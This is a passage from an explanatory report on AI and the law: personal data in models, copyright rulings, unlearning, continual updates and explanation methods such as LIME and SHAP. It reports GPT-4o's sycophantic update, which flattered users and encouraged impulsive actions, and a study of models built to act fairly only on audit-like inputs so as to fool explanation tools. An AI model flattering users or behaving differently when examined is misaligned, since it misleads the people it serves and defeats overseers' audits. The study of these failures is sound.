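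German federal officials have since moved towards the EDPB's position. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) started from the Opinion in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). Two of the commissioner's staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), explain in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that people can extract personal data from large language models but cannot see the data inside them. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that a model that has memorised personal data could itself count as personal data.

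### Do parameters contain copies of works?

Copyright courts face almost the same question, and in November 2025 two of them reached opposite results within a week.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty withdrew its main claim, about copying during training, because it could offer no evidence that the training took place in Britain, according to Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) sets out the narrower claim that remained. Importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work can break British copyright law, and Getty argued that the model's weights were such a copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument on 4 November because the model "does not store or reproduce any copyright works".

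GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. OpenAI argued that its models reflect only statistical patterns and that users are responsible for what they ask for. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court decided largely in GEMA's favour. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, in the words of Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

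The court relied partly on how easily the lyrics could be extracted. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, simply asking for a song's lyrics was enough. The court held that a work can be fixed in numerical probabilities as well as in any other form, and that GEMA did not have to show which parameters hold which line. German law allows copying for text and data mining, but Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, notes that the court applied this exception only to preparing the training data, not to training the model itself.

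The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. They concern different models and laws, and the Munich court considered lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word. Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that both descriptions can be accurate, since the same model may contain nearly all of one book and almost nothing of another. To find out whether a model contains a particular work, a court has to test that model for that work.

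Neither case is over. The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal, and the judge explains in The National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that the question is new and reasonable lawyers may differ on it. OpenAI has also appealed and insists that its models keep no copies of training data that anyone could simply retrieve (Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026)). Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* reported at the end of July 2026 that there was still no final decision.

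That report concerned GEMA's second win before the same Munich chamber, against Suno, whose model generates music. GEMA had entered the original lyrics, the title and a style for six pieces. According to DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*, it gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm, yet the court recognised the original music in the results. This judgment isn't final either.

### What deletion would require

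Deleting a loan from the lender's training table doesn't change the model. The loan has already shifted the parameters, and an engineer can't simply reverse that shift, because every later correction started from the shifted values. The only sure way to remove the loan's influence is to retrain the model from the beginning without it. This takes seconds for a model with four parameters and 39,999 remaining loans. For a large language model, it means repeating a very expensive training run for every deletion request, or collecting the requests and leaving that data out of the next model's training.

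Engineers can reduce the computation needed for retraining if they plan for it. The lender could split its loans into ten groups, train a separate model on each, and average the ten scores. To delete a loan, it would then have to retrain only one model on fewer than 4,000 loans. But each model learns from less data, and the approach is hard to apply to a language model whose abilities depend on training one network on as much text as possible.

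Other methods, usually called unlearning, try to approximate retraining. Typically, engineers train the finished model a little further to make the unwanted text less likely, while checking that its other answers stay the same. This is hard to do precisely. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026), summarising guidance from the German federal commissioner, notes that information embedded in a model as statistical patterns is difficult to identify, change or remove.

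The evidence on early unlearning methods is discouraging. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several of them. They retrained the altered models on some of the facts the models were meant to forget, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first group. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy, so most of the information was still in the weights.

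Even rounding can bring information back. Companies often store parameters with fewer digits to save memory. If unlearning moves a parameter from −0.50 to −0.47, rounding to one decimal place returns it to −0.5. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that after unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities, models kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. Rounding to four bits per parameter raised this to 83 percent. Newer methods may do better, but a developer who claims to have removed information should test for both kinds of recovery.

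A failed extraction doesn't prove that a deletion worked. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80 percent with 800 tokens. An engineer who used only the shorter test would have missed most of what the model had stored. The EDPB likewise treats privacy tests as evidence of resistance only to the attacks they cover.

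Many providers instead filter the answers, so that a chatbot refuses to discuss a certain person. This may be enough for someone who wants to stop the chatbot from repeating a false claim. But the filter doesn't change the parameters, and people who have the weights can run the model without it. Even perfect unlearning can't change copies of a published model that people have already downloaded. Users downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 70B more than 105,000 times in May 2025 alone.

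### Keeping records and limiting storage

Investigators need old records to find out why a system made a decision, but the GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data, or make it anonymous, once they no longer need it for their purposes. The GDPR sets no general time limit, so each organisation has to justify how long it keeps the data.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, to keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after the system goes on the market or into use. Providers and the companies that use the system must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, require otherwise.

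Six months can be too short a time to keep a log. If the lender deletes its log of the refusal of 14 May 2026 after six months, an applicant who learns in January 2027 that her credit file was wrong can no longer find out which values the model received. But keeping every log forever means holding sensitive financial data about thousands of people who will never complain, and a thief could steal all of it at once.

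The lender can resolve much of the conflict by separating its records. The formula, the code and the threshold contain no personal data (as long as no weight depends on a single borrower), so the lender can keep them for ten years or longer. It can keep the inputs for each decision until the deadline for legal claims has passed, under restricted access and with names stored separately. The training table is the hardest case, because engineers need it to repeat the training exactly. After deleting the table, the lender can keep its fingerprint, but can only use it to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine.

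A court order can override such a plan. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces its articles. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats deleted by users, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The logs were potential evidence of the kind of extraction that Ahmed and colleagues demonstrated, and nobody could have recovered them once they were deleted.

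But the order covered the private conversations of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case and had reason to believe that the chats they deleted would be erased. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved. A random sample, with names removed, would have intruded on far fewer people and could still have shown how often the articles appeared. The court later took this approach to disclosure when it ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified chats.

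## What changes when a system keeps learning after release?

If the lender keeps its formula for ten years, it can explain any decision from that period, as long as it knows which formula applied on the day. That is easy when the formula never changes, but many systems change after release, in different ways.

### Four ways to handle new data

| Type of system | Lending example | What changes after release |
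|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | The lender uses the same four parameters for years | Nothing in the model, though the applicants may change |
| Retrained model | Engineers retrain the formula every January and test it before use | All the parameters, on a known date |
| Continuously updated model | Every repaid or defaulted loan shifts the parameters | The parameters, after each outcome |
| Fixed model with a changing memory | The chatbot looks up the current credit policy and its notes on the customer | The text the model receives, but not its parameters |

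A chatbot can remember a customer's last visit without further training if its software saves a note and adds it to the next prompt. People easily mistake this kind of changing memory for continued training. *ProTTT* (2026), a paper on personalised language models, describes several ways to give a model knowledge about a user. Developers can put the user's data in the prompt, condense the user's history into a written profile, or generate extra parameters for that user. An engineer can read a profile and delete a line from it, but can't do this with parameters.

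A product can also combine these types. ChatGPT stores memories about its users, and OpenAI retrains the models behind it from time to time.

### How two repayments change a decision

Suppose the lender now applies its training rule after every outcome, with a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Each parameter again changes by the product of the step size, the error and its input. The input for the constant is always 1.

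Two approved customers now repay, one after the other. Both have no late payments (L = 0), a five-year-old account (Y = 5) and two enquiries (E = 2). For the first customer, the model calculates a z of 1, or a 73.1 percent chance of repaying, so the error is 0.269. The update raises the constant by 0.027, the weight on account age by 0.134 and the weight on enquiries by 0.054. The second customer then starts with a predicted chance of 85.9 percent, so her repayment changes the model less.

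| | Constant | Late payments | Account age | Enquiries | Refused applicant's z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the refusal | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.200 | −0.500 | 0 |
| After one repayment | 1.027 | −1.000 | 0.334 | −0.446 | 0.81 |
| After two repayments | 1.041 | −1.000 | 0.405 | −0.418 | 1.23 |

If the refused applicant resubmits the same application, she now passes the threshold of 1 and gets the loan, mainly because the weight on account age has doubled and her account is also five years old. The model has learned nothing new about late payments, because neither customer had any.

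The step size is deliberately high so that the effect is visible after two loans. With a step size of 0.01, it would take 19 such repayments in a row to get her approved.

An explanation therefore holds only for one version of the model. On the day of the refusal, a loan officer could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan without the late payment. Two repayments later, she qualifies despite it. An officer who checks her complaint with the current parameters would get 1.23 and might wrongly conclude that the refusal was a mistake. The version entry in the decision log prevents this error only if the lender has also kept that version.

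Saving four parameters after every loan takes 16 bytes per loan. Saving a 140-gigabyte language model after each of 1,000 updates would take 140 terabytes. Engineers could instead save the starting version and every update in order, then replay the updates to rebuild any later version, although rounding differences could make the result inexact.

### Drift and forgetting

A fixed model avoids this problem but may become outdated through drift, a growing mismatch between the data it learned from and the data it now receives. Drift can have a technical cause. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital's new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images. Changes in people's habits can also cause drift. If comparison websites lead careful borrowers to request quotes from five lenders, the formula takes 2.5 points off their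 scores for shopping around.

Retraining can correct this, but only after a delay. The lender may have to wait a year or more to find out whether a borrower repays, so even a model that learns from every outcome partly reflects last year's borrowers. The inputs give an earlier warning, because engineers can see at once that the average number of enquiries has doubled, even if they don't yet know what this means for repayment.

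Updating has its own drawback, because new lessons can overwrite old ones. Consider an applicant with three late payments, a 12-year-old account and no enquiries. The original formula gives her a score of 0.4, so she is refused. After the model is updated on the two repayments, she scores 2.9 and passes easily. Neither repayment provided any evidence about people with late payments, yet the update undid part of what the model had learned from 40,000 loans.

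When a neural network learns something new, it can lose what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured it by teaching small Qwen3 models twenty invented facts, one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. After the last fact, they asked the models about the first nineteen. Models that had learned each fact from a repeated statement answered 1 percent of the questions correctly. Models that had learned from 24 varied examples per fact answered 46 percent correctly.

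The researchers then taught the models one fact followed by ten others, and changed the training method for each part. Using varied examples for the ten later facts improved recall of the first fact by 37.6 percentage points on average, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference. Engineers therefore can't protect an old skill just by teaching it thoroughly, and need to test it again after each update.

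Forgetting doesn't reliably delete information either. In 54 cases, the models failed every question about a fact they had learned from repeated statements, yet a typical model still kept 69 percent of the increase that training had produced in the statement's log-probability. The exact figures may not apply to commercial models, which are much larger. But the finding fits the results on unlearning, where information also remained in the weights after a model stopped giving it in answers.

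### Feedback loops

A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. In lending, this loop is especially hard to correct because a lender never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Suppose the second customer in the example had defaulted. The error would have been −0.859, and the score for anyone with her record would have dropped from 1.81 to −0.77. The lender would then refuse everyone with that record, even if 80 percent of them would have repaid. Repayments by other customers could still raise the shared weights, but the model would get no direct evidence about this group.

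Mistaken approvals are easier to correct than mistaken refusals, because the lender can see the resulting defaults. To detect mistaken refusals, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants below the threshold. It would lose money on some of these loans, but without them it can't find out how many good borrowers it turns away.

### When users shape the system

Users can quickly change a system, as Microsoft learned in March 2016 when it released Tay, an experimental chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the bot began repeating users' offensive remarks within hours and eventually produced racially and politically charged posts of its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the bot's ability to comment. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research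 apologised for the tweets, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

A bot can repeat an insult without any change to its model's parameters, since a program can store the phrase and reuse it. To repair the bot, an engineer would first have to find out whether the problem was in its memory or its parameters. Either way, tests before release can't cover everything that strangers will later teach a system.

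Users can also change a system without meaning to. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer the later stages of training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably pushed the model towards agreement. Together with other changes, they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked useful when OpenAI tested it separately.

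OpenAI had tested the combined update as well. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and the user test relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called that decision wrong.

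By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had retrained the model as a separate version and still had the old one. Engineers can restore an earlier version of a continuously updated model only if they save copies along the way.

### New versions under an old name

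OpenAI expected the April update to be a subtle change, so it didn't announce it in advance. Companies that build on someone else's model may also notice that its behaviour has changed but not know why.

The best-known measurement of such changes compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The researchers initially asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

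But all 500 numbers in the first test were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it wasn't. In most cases, neither version checked for divisors. The paper concludes that the model's behaviour had changed, but finds no evidence that it had lost ability.

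The revised study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), used 500 primes and 500 other numbers. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The March version probably did better here than in the critics' test because the critics had left out numbers with small factors, such as even numbers, which are easy to rule out as primes.

Much of the fall came from a change in how the model followed the prompt's instruction to reason step by step. The March version did so, in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version usually gave just a yes or no. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6 percent. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same test, from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

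The critics are therefore right that the study doesn't prove a general decline. But if a company's software relies on step-by-step answers, a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker, but thought "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

Newer models have the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can assign an existing model name to a newer version without notifying the customer's software. A lender can request a dated version if the provider offers one, but this only postpones the change. In 2023, OpenAI kept dated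 versions available for just a few months.

### Language models that update their parameters in use

Researchers are also developing language models that change some of their weights while answering. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on updating weights during use and describes the field as growing fast.

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), a paper from ByteDance and Peking University, describes a method that lets an ordinary language model adjust one part of its repeated processing blocks as it works through a long text. The model updates the weights in that part, called "fast weights", after each chunk of text, using an objective based on predicting the next token. The other parameters stay fixed.

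Fast weights usually hold information about a single input. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from the slower, pretrained parameters, which stay the same during use. If the lender's chatbot worked this way, one customer's conversation would not affect the next customer's answers. Nobody could read the fast weights like a written note, but an engineer with the original model and the full conversation could recompute them.

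Other methods keep what the model has learned. Some turn its reasoning into lasting memories, while others add a "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into the long-term parameters. Someone investigating a conversation would then also need the history of all earlier updates. If customers share those parameters, one customer's false statement could also affect what the chatbot tells another.

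For now, facts that change are probably safer in text than in the model's weights. When O'Neill and colleagues put a fact in the prompt of the unchanged model, it answered 91 percent of questions correctly. They graded these answers more leniently than those behind the 46 percent figure, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Putting a fact in the prompt also avoids overwriting anything else the model has learned.

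### Approving a system that will change

Regulators usually approve a product as it is at one point in time. Requiring a new approval for every update might lead manufacturers to leave known faults in place to avoid the paperwork. But if no update needed approval, the original approval would soon mean little because the product would have changed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this with predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and can then make the listed changes without a new application for each, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that the plan include the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

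A plan for a model that detects pneumonia on X-rays might allow yearly retraining with images from new machines. It could require testing each updated version on images from hospitals that supplied no training data, and block the update if the model missed more cases than before in any age group. The assessment would cover risks such as worse performance on images from older machines.

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

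The lender's documentation might allow the weight on account age to move between 0.15 and 0.25. The first repayment in the example would raise it to 0.334, so the software should reject that update. But a permitted range of −10 to 10 would allow almost any formula. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A vague plan is a greater danger under the European rule because providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the assessment themselves, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before approving the device.

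Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so the lender would have to decide whether to approve a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse.

The rules on modifications fit general-purpose chatbots less well because, as CERRE points out, these systems generally have no initial conformity assessment to compare a new version with. An update like the one in April 2025 would therefore have no approved baseline, even if it changed the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive.

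Assessing each system separately can also miss problems. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one model to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to warn of complications afterwards. The second model sets its alarm threshold according to the first model's risk score. A planned update makes the first model more accurate for elderly patients, but it also changes what a given score means. The warning model may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

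Recital 155 of the AI Act says that monitoring after release should, where relevant, cover how a system interacts with other AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. It kept the exception for predetermined changes and gave the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

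## How far can the output of a scoring model be explained?

Knowing which version of a model scored an applicant does not explain why the applicant was refused. A lender can use a scoring model simple enough for people to read, or use a complex one and calculate explanations afterwards with a separate method. With a readable model, people can see how the score was actually calculated, but the score may be less accurate. The separate methods work with almost any model, but people easily misread their results, and a dishonest lender can manipulate them.

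### Models that people can read

Multiplying the lending formula by ten turns it into a scorecard that a loan officer can check in her head. Every applicant starts with 10 points, loses 10 for each late payment and 5 for each enquiry, and gains 2 for each year of account age. An applicant needs 10 points to get the loan, and the refused applicant ends up with 0.

A short decision tree applies a few tests in turn. It might approve everyone with no late payments and at most two enquiries, and approve the rest only if their oldest account is at least eight years old. If an applicant with a late payment and a five-year-old account is refused, those two facts are the complete reason. The drawback is that the cutoffs are sharp, so a one-month difference in account age can decide the outcome.

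An additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

z = f₁(L) + f₂(Y) + f₃(E)

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats scorecards as a special case of linear models, and linear models as a special case of additive ones. People read an additive model from one plot per input, plus a heatmap for any pair of inputs that the model combines (*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025)). For example, the curve for account age might climb steeply for three years and flatten after ten.

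A leading version is the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that its explanations of single decisions are exact, because the score is the sum of the contributions. With 30 inputs, nobody could keep the whole model in mind, but a loan officer could look up an applicant's 30 contributions and add them. The pneumonia model that exposed the asthma effect was also additive.

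### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions with serious consequences call for models that people can understand. An explanation of a complex model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model imitated the original perfectly, a lender could use it instead. If the two agree only 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a loan applicant can't tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones.

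A model that imitates a scoring model can match its scores and still explain them wrongly. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses only age and criminal history could produce the same pattern. Rudin concludes that ProPublica's model could not establish what COMPAS calculates, though she doesn't claim that COMPAS is fair.

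Complexity also causes practical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges must consider separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does. She thinks the hardest obstacle to using such simple models is commercial, because a company can't easily charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy.

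### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. She writes that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on data tables with meaningful columns, once the data has been carefully prepared. A table of past loans is data of this kind, but a photograph isn't.

Recent comparisons support a weaker version of this claim. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets, with 68,500 runs. They found no strict trade-off, so a readable model can be as accurate as a complex one, though it may not always be. They first posted the study in September 2024, so the experiments are older than the publication date suggests.

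The best evidence against Rudin comes from researchers who want readable models to succeed. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a more flexible additive model and compares it on 24 datasets with XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many decision trees. The new model closed a median of 31 percent of the performance gap between ordinary additive models and XGBoost when predicting categories, such as repaid or defaulted, and 37 percent when predicting quantities, so most of the gap typically remained. A remaining gap of a third of a percentage point may be acceptable in exchange for a model that staff can check, but a gap of more than three points probably isn't.

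The gap tends to appear where several inputs matter only in combination. For example, enquiries might predict default only among people who have both a recent late payment and a new account. Separate curves for each input can't represent this pattern, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by such combinations. These models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

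Lenders also can't look up which readable model will suit them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for predicting categories. The study included no complex models, so it doesn't directly test Rudin's claim. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) still describes a trade-off between logistic regression, which is easier to interpret, and large collections of decision trees, which predict better.

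Benchmarks that keep the data fixed may understate how well readable models can perform. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different methods varied by at most 1 percent on the same data. Reading the models revealed faults in the data and false assumptions about how it was collected, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

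Her claim therefore holds often enough that a lender should try a readable model before buying a complex one. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving to additive ones, and measuring the gain from each step.

A readable model can still have flaws. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different training methods can produce additive models that are equally accurate but contradict each other. They also found that models using only a few inputs can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. For example, a lender that drops an input to shorten its scorecard may not notice that the input mattered for a few hundred self-employed borrowers.

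### LIME: a simple formula around one applicant

Suppose the lender uses a complex model anyway, perhaps one it has bought and can't open. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only to send the model inputs and receive its outputs. For the refused applicant, it works like this:

1. The software makes many artificial variants of her record by randomly changing the inputs.
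2. It sends every variant to the model and notes the score.
3. It gives more weight to variants that resemble her real record.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted scores, preferring one with few inputs.
5. It presents the weights of this formula as the explanation.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) give the mathematics in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. The software looks for the simple formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

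Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, x′ is a variant, π(x′) is its closeness to the real record, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many inputs.

The result depends on how much the variants differ from the applicant. The lending model with the extra unit from the first section, which subtracts 0.8 · max(0, L + E − 2) from the score, shows this. For simplicity, the example varies only the number of enquiries and gives all variants equal weight. With one to three enquiries, the fitted weight is −1.3 per enquiry. With zero to four, it is −1.14, because the variants now include people with so few enquiries that the extra unit has no effect. Both weights are correct for their ranges, since the score doesn't follow a single straight line and a linear fit can only approximate it over a chosen range.

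### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP asks how much each input contributed to the difference between the applicant's score and an average score. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. The share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than j, n is the total number of inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from a reference group. The formula gives a weighted average of the changes in v(S) from adding input j to each set S.

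If the reference group averages half a late payment, a ten-year-old account and one enquiry, its average score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2. The share of account age is the weighted average of the changes in score when the applicant's five years replace the average ten. The score falls from 2 to 1 if the other two inputs are still at their averages, from 1.5 to 0.5 if either her late payment or her enquiries have already replaced the average, and from 1 to 0 if both have. The four cases have weights of ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓, and since the change is −1 in each, the share is −1.0.

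Now suppose the reference group's accounts average five years instead, with everything else the same.

| Input | Applicant | Average, older accounts | Share | Average, newer accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Account age | 5 | 10 | −1.0 | 5 | 0 |
| Enquiries | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Score, and sum of shares | 0 | 2 | −2.0 | 1 | −1.0 |

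Account age is the main reason for a borrower's low score in one explanation and plays no part in another. Both explanations are correct because they compare her with different groups of borrowers. Her short history lowers her score by a full point relative to borrowers whose accounts average ten years, but makes no difference relative to borrowers whose accounts are on average as old as hers.

The reason given for rejecting a loan applicant depends on the group she is compared with, so whoever chooses that group influences the answer she gets. A lender that would rather not discuss account age could compare her with a group that has newer accounts without lying. An honest explanation has to name the group, and should use one that makes sense to the applicant, such as people who narrowly got the loan.

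The shares also don't show the applicant what to change to get the loan. Her late payment has a share of only −0.5, but without it her score would rise by a full point and she would get the loan. A counterfactual explanation would show this directly. The gap between an input's share and the effect of removing it can be larger when inputs interact. Suppose the model includes the extra unit, and the reference is a single borrower with no late payments and no enquiries. The unit lowers the applicant's score by 0.8 points, but only because she has both a late payment and two enquiries. SHAP therefore assigns 0.4 to each, although removing either one would restore the full 0.8.

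Three inputs have eight combinations and 30 have more than a billion, so for most large models the software has to use shortcuts. One common shortcut, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear formula much as LIME does, but derives the weights from Shapley's rule.

### Hiding a biased model

LIME and SHAP both send the model artificial records, which often look unlike real ones. For example, an applicant might have 1.7 enquiries. A dishonest lender can exploit this difference to hide discrimination. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate against real people but behave harmlessly whenever it receives a record that looks artificial.

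The researchers used data on 6,172 American defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset they built a model that based its decisions solely on a sensitive trait, race in the first two and gender in the loan data. They then disguised each model by making its response to artificial records depend on a different input. This input was unrelated to race in the first two datasets, and was the size of the repayments relative to income in the loan data.

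LIME was easy to fool. It ranked the harmless input as most important for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91 percent of the loan applicants, even though the disguised models made exactly the same decisions about real cases as the openly biased ones.

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the disguise used one harmless input, it removed the sensitive trait from first place in 84 percent of cases for the defendants, 85 percent for the loan applicants and all cases for the communities. With two harmless inputs, the share fell to 67 percent for the defendants and 71 percent for the communities, partly because SHAP's shares must add up to the full difference in score and so tend to spread over several inputs. The disguise also changed some real decisions. The disguised models made the same decision as the biased originals in 75 to 91 percent of test cases, depending on the dataset.

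A regulator therefore can't use LIME or SHAP results to clear a lender that has a motive to cheat. These models were still heavily biased when they scored real people, so the regulator could detect the problem by comparing approval rates for men and women among actual applicants, or by reading the code.

### When honest methods disagree

Explanations can conflict even when nobody manipulates them. If LIME were applied to the original lending formula with no limit on the number of inputs, it would recover the formula's weights: −1.0 for a late payment, −0.5 for an enquiry and 0.2 for a year of account age. It would rank late payments first and account age last. SHAP, with the older accounts as its reference, ranks account age first and gives it a negative sign. The results differ because LIME estimates the effect of one more year of account age, while SHAP estimates the effect of having five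 years instead of ten. An applicant who received both explanations without knowing this would reasonably think that one was wrong.

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the result. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method but made refusal less likely according to another.

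The researchers based measures of agreement on these complaints. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, so if they share three of their top five, the agreement is 0.6. Using such measures, the researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed.

They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86 percent of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The sample is small, but the participants work with data for a living, so a loan officer is unlikely to do better.

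### What the shares cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness and linearity don't make SHAP's shares a reliable guide to how the model behaves near the applicant. SHAP has often seemed the safest choice because its shares have these mathematical properties. Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, each input's share depends only on its own term.

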